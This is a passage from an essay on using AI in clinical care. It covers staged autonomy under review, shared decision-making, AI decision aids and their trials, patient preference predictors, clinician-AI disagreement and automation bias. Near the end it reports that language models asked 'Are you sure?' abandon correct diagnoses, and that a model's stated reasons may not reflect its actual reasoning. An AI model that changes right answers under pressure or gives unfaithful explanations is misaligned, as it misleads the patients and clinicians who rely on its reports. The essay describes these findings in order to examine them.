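A hospital can begin by running a system silently, so that it makes predictions for real patients but nobody acts on them. If the predictions prove accurate, doctors can start to see the system's advice. Next, the system might act with their approval, and then act alone in a small group of cases, with every case reviewed. Boominathan and colleagues' antibiotic software, which left some cases to the doctor, shows how a system might decide one group of cases and only advise on the rest.

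Before each step, the hospital needs evidence about how the system performs in its next role. Doing well as an adviser to doctors doesn't show that the software is safe without them, because the doctors may have been correcting its mistakes. The hospital should set targets before it sees the results and change one thing at a time. If it starts using the system for a new age group in the same month that it cuts review to a 10% sample, it will check fewer cases among the patients it knows least about.

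Sampling can also miss rare mistakes. Suppose a system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain the same serious error. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Nolla plans to review every side effect, which helps if patients report them. For errors that cause no early symptoms, the hospital should check the riskiest cases instead of relying on a random sample.

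Nolla's adviser hopes to eventually offer the acne service to patients as young as 13. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company can provide only what its approved proposal specifies, and all parties must sign any amendment. If an amendment admits teenagers, they should start at the first stage of review, even if adult patients have done well.

Narrowing the system's role should take less evidence than widening it. A pause is inconvenient and may lengthen waits, but a mistake in an automated system can affect many patients before anyone has convincing statistical evidence of it. An update to the underlying model, a change in the kind of patients who use the system, or a run of unexplained disagreements should each be enough to require a doctor's approval again until someone finds the cause.

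A hospital may also need to stop a system from deciding on the first day it is used there. Bergman mentions the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Its vendor had reported good performance, but when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Any hospital that had relied on the vendor's figures and let the alerts decide which patients got a doctor's attention would have had to reverse that decision.

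## Using the system in shared decision-making

When a system advises, the doctor still has to discuss its output with the patient. A predicted 8% risk of cancer can help them compare a biopsy with another scan, or it can end the discussion before the patient has mentioned a fear of hospitals. The outcome depends largely on when the doctor brings up the figure and what the doctor has asked by then.

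### Models of the conversation

In 1992 the American doctors Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the relationship between doctor and patient. The models make different assumptions about the patient's values, so each leads to a different use of the same prediction:

| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | What the doctor does with an 8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient would agree on what is best | Picks the biopsy or the scan and encourages the patient to accept it |
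| Informative | The patient already knows them | Gives the facts about each option and carries out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | The patient has them but may find them unclear or in conflict | Helps the patient work out what matters most and which option fits |
| Deliberative | The patient may revise them after discussion | Also discusses which health goals are most worth pursuing, without pressuring the patient |

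The Emanuels considered the deliberative model the best ideal, but accepted that other models suit some situations. A risk calculator fits most easily into the informative model, because it supplies a fact and leaves the decision to the patient. That works for people who already know how they feel about a needless biopsy, but few do. Software that recommends a biopsy without first presenting the risk is closer to the paternalistic model, which was McDougall's worry about Watson.

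Cathy Charles, Amiram Gafni and Tim Whelan set out a model of shared decision-making in 1997. It has four conditions: the doctor and patient both take part, share information, work towards agreement, and agree on the treatment. Unlike in the informative model, the doctor may state a preference. A doctor who reads out "8%" and asks "So what would you like to do?" has shared a number, but learned nothing from the patient and done little to help the two of them agree.

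These conditions describe a shared decision but don't set out what a doctor should do in a short appointment. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, therefore proposed three steps: choice talk, option talk and decision talk. Elwyn's later version replaces choice talk with "team talk". *The role of specialty palliative care interdisciplinary team members* summarises the steps in this version. In team talk, the clinician explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. Option talk compares the alternatives, including their harms and benefits. In decision talk, the patient forms an informed preference and makes the decision with the clinician.

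Cancer doctors interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* (2025) liked the model, but said that in practice they discuss options and reach a decision in one step. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* analysed meetings where patients joined the specialists discussing their case. Of the remarks that fitted the model, 78% were option talk, 17% decision talk and only 5% team talk. The specialists usually listed one option, or sometimes two, and did not explicitly invite patients to join in. Prediction software mostly adds material for option talk, so better software could make this imbalance worse unless the doctor makes room for the patient's goals.

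### Three talks about one nodule

The two 72-year-olds with the same nodule need the same three talks, though the talks will go differently. In team talk, the doctor might say, "There's a small spot on your scan, and there is more than one sensible way to deal with it. Before we go through them, what worries you most?" One patient talks about the friend who died of lung cancer, and the other about the bad stay in hospital. The doctor should wait until the patient has answered before mentioning the 8% chance of cancer, because someone who has just heard that figure may find it hard to think about anything else.

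The patient should learn early that software helped to assess the scan. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, argue that patients should know when AI is, or might be, part of their care, and that doctors should be open about what nobody can explain. They offer clinicians a list of questions to work through, starting before they adopt a tool, but had not tried it in a clinic when they wrote the paper. How much to tell the patient depends on what the software did. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, suggest explaining its influence whenever the output is a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising an option, or for deciding how urgent the care is. This applies to the nodule software but not to a spell-checker in the patient's record.

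The system's estimate belongs in option talk. The doctor could say, "Of 100 people with a result like yours, about eight have cancer and 92 don't. We can't tell yet which group you're in, and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The software only estimates how likely the spot is to be cancer. It doesn't consider your heart health or how you'd feel about a biopsy." This explains the system's goal and its uncertainty in less than a minute, without describing how the software works.

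The doctor must know what the number means before saying any of this. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a score of 0.82 isn't necessarily an 82% probability. The hospital's audit should already have established which outcome, period and population the number refers to, and whether the model is well calibrated. If it hasn't, the doctor shouldn't turn the score into "82 people in 100".

The software gives the risk of cancer, but not the chance of a collapsed lung or the likely effect of waiting three months, which the doctor has to find elsewhere. If cancer is the only harm with a number, it may seem more important than the others. For the patient who lost a friend, the most useful fact may be the 92. For the frail patient, the doctor should also explain how heart failure affects the case for a biopsy.

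The software can add little more during decision talk. The patient has to weigh a needless biopsy against a later diagnosis, and the doctor can help by describing both. The doctor can also make a recommendation, provided it starts from what the patient has said: "You told me that not knowing would be the hardest part, so I'd suggest we test this now." If the software displays its own recommendation, the doctor can keep it off the shared screen until the patient has spoken. But if it has influenced the doctor, the patient should hear about it before deciding.

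If the frail patient chooses another scan, the plan should include who will book it, which symptoms should bring it forward and when the doctor and patient will reconsider. Di Palma and colleagues call this making uncertainty "actionable". They also recommend asking patients to explain the reason for the plan in their own words, which tests how clearly the doctor explained it. A patient who answers "because the computer says it isn't cancer" needs a few more minutes of explanation.

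### What the system should show

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to use AI in a consultation, taking the example of a person with diabetes who may need insulin.

In the usual arrangement, software reads the patient's coded records and recommends a treatment, such as starting insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or choose differently. The patient may live alone and be afraid of injecting, but the records don't include this, so it can affect the outcome only if the doctor rejects the advice. Lawton and colleagues fear that doctors will end up checking a machine's conclusions instead of doing what they do best, combining medical knowledge with what they learn from the patient.

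Alternatively, the software could predict outcomes under each treatment, such as the patient's blood test results or risk of a heart attack, without recommending one. The doctor and patient would then discuss the predictions and decide. Lawton and colleagues also imagine a three-way conversation between doctor, patient and a more advanced system. The system could ask the patient about the difficulties of starting insulin, adapt its suggestions to the answers, and explain them to the doctor much as a colleague from another specialty would.

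Lawton and colleagues prefer both alternatives to the usual arrangement, partly because of who gets the blame when advice is wrong. They offer no patient data, but their argument is persuasive for preference-sensitive decisions, because predictions leave patients and doctors to weigh the options themselves. However, predicting the outcome of each treatment accurately is harder than predicting a single risk. As with the sepsis records, doctors may have treated the sickest patients differently, so a chart built from past cases could wrongly suggest that insulin causes heart attacks and frighten patients away from it. Before using such a chart, a clinic should ask how the developers accounted for these differences in treatment.

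The three-way conversation is already technically feasible, but researchers have tested it less. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes an AI mediator for a fictional 16-year-old with kidney disease who has to eat less salt. The doctor wants to protect the kidneys, the parent wants the rules followed, and the teenager wants to eat with friends. The parent's chatbot produces meal plans that fit neither the family's budget nor the school day, and the clinic never sees them. The mediator would instead keep a simple food log, identify where the diet is hardest to follow, and show everyone the same summary at the next appointment. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the story was realistic, but no family has tried the mediator. Making disagreements visible could help this family, though a teenager may be less honest in a log that a parent will read.

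### How different outputs change a doctor's thinking

An AI screen can influence a doctor's choice of treatment even when it gives no advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors finishing their intensive care training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis cases. Each doctor had AI help with three of the cases. The screens drew on the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and combined eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, predicted risks, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan.

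Doctors were much more likely to consider a treatment when the AI merely mentioned it. In one case, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those chose them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. A system that lists options without ranking them can therefore still steer a decision by what it includes or omits.

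Four of the five doctors who saw a screen highlighting a patient's old heart valve problem looked for further evidence, concluded that the problem had gone, and felt able to give more fluid. Some doctors reconsidered a plan when they learned that few colleagues had chosen it, with one remarking, "Pretty much nobody did that." Doctors often rejected direct recommendations, and seldom accepted one that conflicted with their own assessment unless it led them to see the case differently.

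When the screen showed no meaningful difference in outcome between two plans, some doctors felt free to follow their usual practice. In a shared decision, the same information would give the doctor a good reason to ask what the patient wants, because the patient's wishes can decide between two treatments when survival looks equally likely with either. The doctors also disagreed about which outcome was worth predicting. One thought survival mattered most because nothing else matters to a patient who dies, while another was more interested in how to get patients off their blood pressure drugs.

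Sivaraman and colleagues studied how the doctors reasoned, not whether they chose well, and no patients took part. The counts are rough because so few doctors saw each screen, but they are still a good reason to test the list of options as carefully as the predictions.

d'Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, studied how general practice staff in England would use a richer display. They interviewed three nurses, two pharmacists and ten general practitioners (GPs), some still in training. The interviewees saw a mock-up of OPTIMAL, a tool for patients with several long-term conditions. The invented patient had diabetes, obesity, heart disease and high blood pressure, and now had depression. For each antidepressant, the screen showed how likely it was to help, its predicted effects on the other conditions, and which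 illness the patient might develop next.

Only one of the 15 found this too much information for a consultation. More were unsure how much of it patients would want. One GP thought many patients would rather hear their options, the main risks and the doctor's opinion. A nurse or pharmacist would have hidden the predicted risk of death, because it would "scare the living daylights out of them". Hiding it could deprive some patients of the fact they care about most. It may be better to add a box showing what would happen with no new drug, as one GP wanted. A 6% risk of death sounds alarming on its own, but much less so if the risk without the drug is 5%.

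The mock-up compared only drugs, though talking therapy is also a treatment for depression. Merely mentioning diuretics strongly influenced the intensive care doctors, so leaving out talking therapy could matter more than any figure on the screen. One GP doubted that anyone could consult the tool, check the guidelines and hear what the patient wants in ten minutes. Many medication reviews also now take place by phone, where the patient can't see a screen. Several GPs admitted that shared decision-making can be a polite name for persuading patients to do what the doctor has already chosen, and a chart full of predictions would make that persuasion easier. The clinician's screen can show everything, but the patient's version should probably start with two or three outcomes that the patient has said matter, with the rest available on request.

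### Trials of AI decision aids

The best evidence so far comes from two randomised trials at one clinic in Austin, Texas, in people with advanced knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement. The decision is preference-sensitive because exercise, weight loss and painkillers are alternatives and about one in five people are dissatisfied after the operation. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) reported on 129 patients in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, and Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) reported on 201 more in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*.

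The decision aid had three parts. The first explained the condition and the treatments. The second asked how much pain relief patients wanted, whether they could take time to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. The third predicted each patient's chance of benefit and of complications from surgery, using a model trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had had the operation. Surgeon and patient both looked at the resulting report. The comparison groups received only the first part.

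| | 2021: full aid | 2021: education only | 2025: full aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality score, out of 100 | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Patients giving top marks for shared decision-making | 88% | 53% | 68% | 59% |
| Length of consultation, in minutes | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Knee health at last follow-up, out of 100 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

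Patients in both trials reported better decisions with the full aid, and consultations were not significantly longer. In the second trial, patients who used the full aid also reported less regret after six to nine months, and 91% of them got the treatment they had said they wanted, compared with 76% in the other group. Shared decision-making clearly improved in the first trial, but in the second the difference could easily have been due to chance. Most patients in both groups of the second trial gave shared decision-making the top score, which left little room for improvement.

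The knee results in the second trial are harder to believe. The 22-point gap is larger than the 15-point change that counts as a noticeable improvement, and it came from a different conversation before treatment. The extra operations can't explain it, because even if ten more operations per 100 patients had each taken a knee from the worst possible score to the best, the average would have risen by only ten points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who took part in the decision were more engaged and followed their treatment plans better. That may explain part of the gap, but so may the fact that patients and surgeons knew who had received the full aid and patients scored their own knees. Another clinic would need to repeat the result before anyone promised patients that the aid would improve their knees.

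Neither trial shows what the AI added, because the comparison groups received neither the predictions nor the questions about preferences. Asking patients what they want may improve decisions without any software. Di Palma and colleagues recommend comparing AI aids with both usual care and a good decision aid that has no AI. In Austin, that would have meant adding a third group that answered the preference questions but saw no predictions.

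The predictions also covered only surgery, so patients saw a personal estimate for one option and general information about the rest. In both trials, more people had surgery with the full aid, though neither difference was statistically significant. Simply adding the trials together gives 41 of 170 patients who had an operation with the full aid and 22 of 160 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. More surgery may have been right for these patients, since most got what they wanted. The increase could also mean that a personal prediction makes an option more attractive. A developer could test this by adding predictions for exercise and physiotherapy.

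Results elsewhere are mixed. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two trials by Nick Bansback's team, which gave knee patients a decision aid and their surgeons a report on each patient's likely outcomes. In one trial, patients made better decisions, mainly because they knew more. The other found no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life, perhaps because a busy surgical clinic left too little time to use the tools. In Austin, by contrast, reviewing the report was a fixed part of the visit. Researchers have also designed trials in other health systems. *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement* (Lange, Deckert and colleagues, 2021) describes one at several centres, and *An AI-based patient-specific clinical decision support system for OA patients* (Kastrup, Bjerregaard and colleagues, 2023) describes one at a Danish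 hospital.

### What the reviews found

Systematic reviews cover more conditions but provide less evidence on whether decisions improve. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 studies of what patients and clinicians thought of such tools. Patients mostly found them clear and easy to use. Clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, and too much or too little treatment. Patients could like a tool without trusting it. In a study of an app that checks photographs of skin for cancer, 60% of the 48 patients thought it would speed up diagnosis, but 85% were concerned about its accuracy without a physical examination.

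The searches for that review ended in February 2022, before chatbots became common, and many of the tools were simple risk calculators. The review also collected opinions, which can be favourable even when a tool leads people to choose badly. Di Palma and colleagues summarise two further reviews. One covered 39 publications on AI in planning care with patients, but they were too varied to combine into a single estimate of benefit. The other covered 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts what patients value. Most were theoretical or at an early stage, and few of the tools helped patients think about their own priorities.

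### Patients who want the doctor to choose

Some patients listen to the options and say, "You're the doctor, you decide." That is a choice too, and a doctor who keeps pressing them to decide isn't respecting it. But the doctor still needs to know something about their lives, or the recommendation will reflect the doctor's values instead of theirs. One question is often enough, such as "What would you most want to avoid?" The doctor can then recommend an option, such as a repeat scan, explain how it fits the answer, and check that the patient agrees. A patient who trusts a doctor to choose has not agreed to follow the software, so the doctor shouldn't simply pass on its recommendation.

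Asking each patient how involved they want to be is more reliable than judging by age or schooling. GPs in the OPTIMAL study expected younger or more educated people to be keener on sharing decisions. But about 69% of the patients in the first Austin trial had no education beyond high school, and they reported better decisions with the full aid. Only 17 of the 162 eligible people declined to take part, though people who join a trial may be keener than most.

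### Emergencies

The Emanuels accepted the paternalistic model in emergencies, when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. The intensive care staff whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed described the first hours of sepsis similarly. They follow a protocol and start antibiotics and fluids on suspicion, because delay is usually worse than some unnecessary treatment. A system can help by prompting the next step, but charts that compare options would mostly get in the way.

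Few emergencies stay that urgent for long. Once the patient's blood pressure is stable, the doctors have to decide how long to continue intensive treatment, and the patient's or family's views matter a great deal in that decision. Some conversations are possible even earlier. Hassan and colleagues include COMPASS, a tablet program that predicts a stroke patient's condition after three months with and without clot-dissolving treatment. If the predictions are ready at the same time as the scan, a doctor can show them to the patient or a relative in about a minute. In a real emergency, the doctor should act first and explain later, including any part the software played.

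### Patients who bring their own AI's advice

In *Your Doctor Is Being Told to Listen*, Elwyn (2026) discusses an editorial by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz. Krumholz says that about a third of American adults have used AI for health advice, and he wants doctors to ask such patients, "What have you learned so far, and what do you think it means?" Di Palma and colleagues would also ask what the patient typed, what information the chatbot had, what its full answer was, and whether the patient has already acted on it.

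Suppose the frail patient arrives with a chatbot's printout recommending a biopsy. The chatbot may have been given the scan report and the 8% figure, but not told about the heart failure. The doctor can agree with what is right, such as the description of the nodule, and then explain how heart failure changes the options. The doctor can also ask what the patient found convincing or frightening, because a patient who wanted reassurance that nobody had forgotten them needs a different response from one who has decided on a biopsy.

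Elwyn advises patients to ask AI for a list of reasonable options instead of the best treatment, since it has little information about what matters to them. This is good advice because language models readily recommend a single course of action. Elwyn also suggests asking the chatbot how sure it is, but patients should be careful with the reply. Di Palma and colleagues describe a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" without giving new information made the diagnoses less accurate overall, because the models changed more right answers than wrong ones. A second opinion from the same chatbot is of little use, and checking the answer against a guideline or with a doctor is safer.

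Krumholz expects future AI to find out a patient's priorities and recommend whatever fits them. Elwyn objects that most people facing a new and complicated choice don't have ready-made priorities. They form their priorities while weighing the options, which can be slow and painful and goes best with the help of someone who knows them. AI can still help a patient rehearse at home by thinking through what they would give up with each option. The objection also applies to any program that asks a few questions about values and then ranks treatments, because it may record a preference that the patient would have dropped after ten minutes of discussion.

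### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose the frail patient arrives at the hospital unconscious with severe pneumonia, and the doctors need to know whether to use a ventilator. In many countries, a relative must try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Most people leave no written instructions, and when they do, those instructions often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025). Many relatives find the responsibility agonising, and they guess wrong about a third of the time, a problem that *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) also raises.

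In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor, a statistical aid. Researchers would survey many people about their age, background, attitudes and wishes in various medical situations. The predictor would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea and its problems. Critics objected that a decision about one person's life should rest on that person's own reasons, not on what others of the same age and religion tend to want.

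Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed addressing this with a language model trained further on material from the individual patient, such as social media posts. The model would act as a kind of simulation of the patient and predict what they would choose. In this case, its training material might include messages saying "never again" from the weeks after the bad hospital stay, and it might predict that the patient would refuse the ventilator.

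The patient in the example may have written those messages in a low moment, or been referring to the food and the noise rather than to life-saving treatment. An Italian ethics committee for intensive care, which Di Palma and colleagues cite, warned against treating digital traces as expressed wishes. People write differently for friends, employers and strangers, and may change their minds without posting about it. Training a model on someone's messages also raises the question of who agreed to it. A convincing imitation of the patient could put more pressure on a grieving family than a statistic would.

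A more basic objection appears in the title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), where "P4" is short for the personalised predictor. The predictor could be unnecessary if the patient once wrote to a sister, "I never want to be on a ventilator," because the sister can show the doctor the message. If the patient wrote only about football and the garden, it could be unhelpful because a model would have little to learn from. It would be most useful between these extremes, when hints are scattered across thousands of messages that no relative could read overnight. Nobody knows how common such cases are or how well a model would do with them.

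*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) is the proposers' reply to their published critics. It accepts that some of the concerns have weight, but denies that they are reasons not to develop the predictor. Research seems reasonable, since relatives' guesses are a low standard to beat. A fair test would ask people what they want, then compare how well the model and their relatives predict the answers without seeing them. Even then, healthy people's answers may not match what they would want once ill. Accuracy wouldn't settle whether to use the predictor either, because some people would rather have a daughter decide, even wrongly, than a program.

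If a hospital ever uses such a predictor, the predictor should only advise, and the family should see the messages the prediction is based on so that they can judge them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours digital tools that help people make their own choices. The frail patient can still speak at the nodule appointment, so the doctor could take a few minutes to ask about ventilators and write down the answer.

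## When the system and the clinician disagree

Suppose the nodule software recommends another scan, but the doctor wants a biopsy. No single rule, such as giving the doctor the last word, can suit every conflict like this, because they arise for different reasons. The doctor may have misjudged the risk of cancer, may have information the software lacks, or may fear a missed cancer more than the patient does.

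Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine three rules proposed by others: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking another doctor. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient, who has had bad experiences with these drugs. Both plans are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. Deferring to the AI or overruling it would miss a reasonable compromise, a short course of the drug. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement, because the right response depends on where the disagreement comes from.

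### Sorting the disagreement

The doctor can find the source of a disagreement by checking three things in order. The first is whether the software had all the facts the doctor is relying on, because missing facts often explain a difference in estimated risk. The second is whether the doctor and the software would estimate the same risk from the same facts. The third is whether they would still recommend different actions if their risk estimates matched.

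| Disagreement over | Example | Who has the better claim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The doctor has an old scan that the software never received | Whoever has the fact, once someone has checked it |
| The probability | From the same scan, the software estimates 8% and the doctor 20% | Whoever has been more accurate in similar cases |
| How to weigh the outcomes | Both accept 8%, but only one favours a biopsy | The patient, or the hospital if other patients bear the cost |

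This only works if the doctor can see the probability behind a recommendation. If the screen shows only "biopsy", the doctor can't tell whether the software estimated a high risk of cancer or applied a low threshold.

### Three disagreements about the nodule patients

The patient who lost a friend to lung cancer has a biopsy threshold of 5%, so the software's estimate of 8% favours a biopsy. Then the doctor finds a three-year-old scan from another hospital showing the nodule at the same size. Solid nodules that stay the same size for two years are very rarely cancer, so a biopsy no longer makes sense even for this patient. Once the doctor has checked that both scans show the same nodule, the doctor's judgement should take priority over the software's estimate.

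The fact also has to be one the software has not already used. A doctor who raises the estimate because the patient has emphysema would count the emphysema twice, since the Brock model already includes it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction tend to find too many exceptions.

Suppose there is no old scan, and the doctor and the software disagree about the probability. The doctor puts the risk at 20% because of the nodule's spiky edge, while the software, which has already taken the edge into account, estimates 8%. For the patient with a 5% threshold, both figures lead to a biopsy, so the disagreement doesn't need to be settled. For the frail patient, whose threshold is 10%, the doctor's figure leads to a biopsy and the software's to waiting.

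The hospital could look up earlier nodules that the software gave about an 8% chance of cancer and doctors gave about 20%. If nine in every 100 turned out to be cancer, this doctor should mostly defer to the software. If 22 did, the doctor's estimate deserves more weight. Many hospitals won't have such records, in which case another radiologist's reading or a PET-CT may help. A PET-CT is especially useful because it provides new evidence rather than another opinion on the same scan.

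Finally, suppose the hospital's language model has the scan, the 8% estimate of cancer risk and the full history of heart failure, and still recommends a biopsy for the frail patient. The doctor accepts the same information but recommends a scan in three months. No further test can resolve this disagreement, because it is about how many needless biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer sooner. For this patient, a biopsy is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 10%, so waiting is the better choice and the doctor's advice prevails. If the threshold were 5%, the model's advice would fit the patient better.

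*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects that patients can't reasonably settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI system if they can't assess either one. This is a good reason not to ask a patient whether the risk is 8% or 20%. The objection is much weaker when the disagreement is about how to weigh outcomes, because a patient can decide how bad a needless biopsy would be without knowing who predicts cancer better.

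### AI as a second opinion

Doctors already deal with disagreement among themselves by asking for a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, considered whether AI could provide one. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can exchange reasons, and either may change their mind. Kempt and Nagel argued that AI can't take part in such an exchange or bear responsibility for the result, so the doctor in charge can neither confirm the AI's diagnosis nor easily justify rejecting it.

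They compared this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. The doctor in charge shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. They therefore proposed a "rule of disagreement". If the AI agrees with the doctor, the doctor may go ahead. If it contradicts the doctor, another doctor must give an opinion.

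The point about responsibility still holds, but another part of this argument is out of date. Language models now produce reasons for their answers and replies to objections, although the stated reasons may not show how the model reached its answer.

The rule is weakest when the doctor and the AI agree. Jongsma and Sand replied in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, since the two can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the program shares half of the doctor's mistakes, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and an agreed answer is right only 87.5% of the time. They also disagree in 20% of cases instead of 32%, so the rule triggers fewer checks even though agreement is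 less reliable. A nodule program trained on radiologists' opinions may well share their mistakes.

Pozzi and colleagues add that waiting for a second doctor could harm a patient with a clot, and that the second doctor might propose a third treatment. The rule also suits diagnoses better than choices of treatment. If the disagreement is about how bad a needless biopsy would be, a second doctor mainly adds another person's values.

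Clinicians who use such software often don't see it as a second opinion. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 people who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, most of whom had used AI tools. They described AI as one tool among many, a check on a decision they had already made, a second opinion, or a guide for beginners. Experienced clinicians sought a second opinion from it only in the few cases where they were still unsure. One participant compared using it to having another person in the room, and another compared it to "a less expert colleague". A dermatologist who still worried about a mole would cut it out even if the AI classified it as harmless.

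Many of these clinicians used AI mainly for reassurance. The intensive care doctors Sivaraman and colleagues observed also grew more confident when the software matched their plan. That confidence is justified only if the software's mistakes differ from the doctors'. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, many physicians preferred to finish their own assessment before consulting the system, and often returned to that assessment when they couldn't follow the system's reasoning.

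Patients also disagree about whether AI can give a second opinion. For *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 heart patients in Germany and the Netherlands about using AI to help decide who should get an implanted defibrillator. Some accepted AI as a second opinion. One firmly rejected the idea, saying a second opinion has to come from another doctor or scientist, and compared the AI's output to a blood test. Another wanted AI to counter doctors' convictions "a little bit", after having treatments that later seemed unnecessary.

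In a 2021 survey of 229 patients, *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* found that 67% would follow the doctor's diagnosis if it conflicted with the AI's, 3% would follow the AI's, and most of the rest were undecided. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026) found similar caution in focus groups, where only one participant would have trusted the AI's diagnosis and accepted treatment for it.

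The patient who compared the output to a blood test described it more usefully. Doctors know tests have error rates, and they don't expect the results to reflect what the patient wants.

### What happens when people check AI output

A doctor with AI may do worse than one of them would alone, although many hospitals assume that the two together will do better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

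The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the two together outperformed either alone, but when the AI did, the two together performed worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. In spotting fake reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

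The AI in these experiments is outdated, because it predates the models that doctors use today. The experiments also provide little evidence about how to divide work between people and AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance.

Another limitation is that participants rarely learned whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included groups that received the correct answers. When people saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they saw both the explanations and the answers, they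 did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range includes no benefit. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive the answers or not, so other differences could explain the gap. Still, it is a reason to tell doctors how their cases turned out. With lung nodules, the outcome may not be known for two years, so a hospital could start new users on old cases with known answers.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one reason clinician-AI pairs do badly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced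 radiologists were right 82% of the time after a correct suggestion and 45.5% after a wrong one, so they too were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was bad.

Explanations may not protect clinicians from bad AI advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. When the biased model also showed which parts of the image it had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI.

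Training doctors to use AI doesn't necessarily stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Those who received language model advice with errors planted in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

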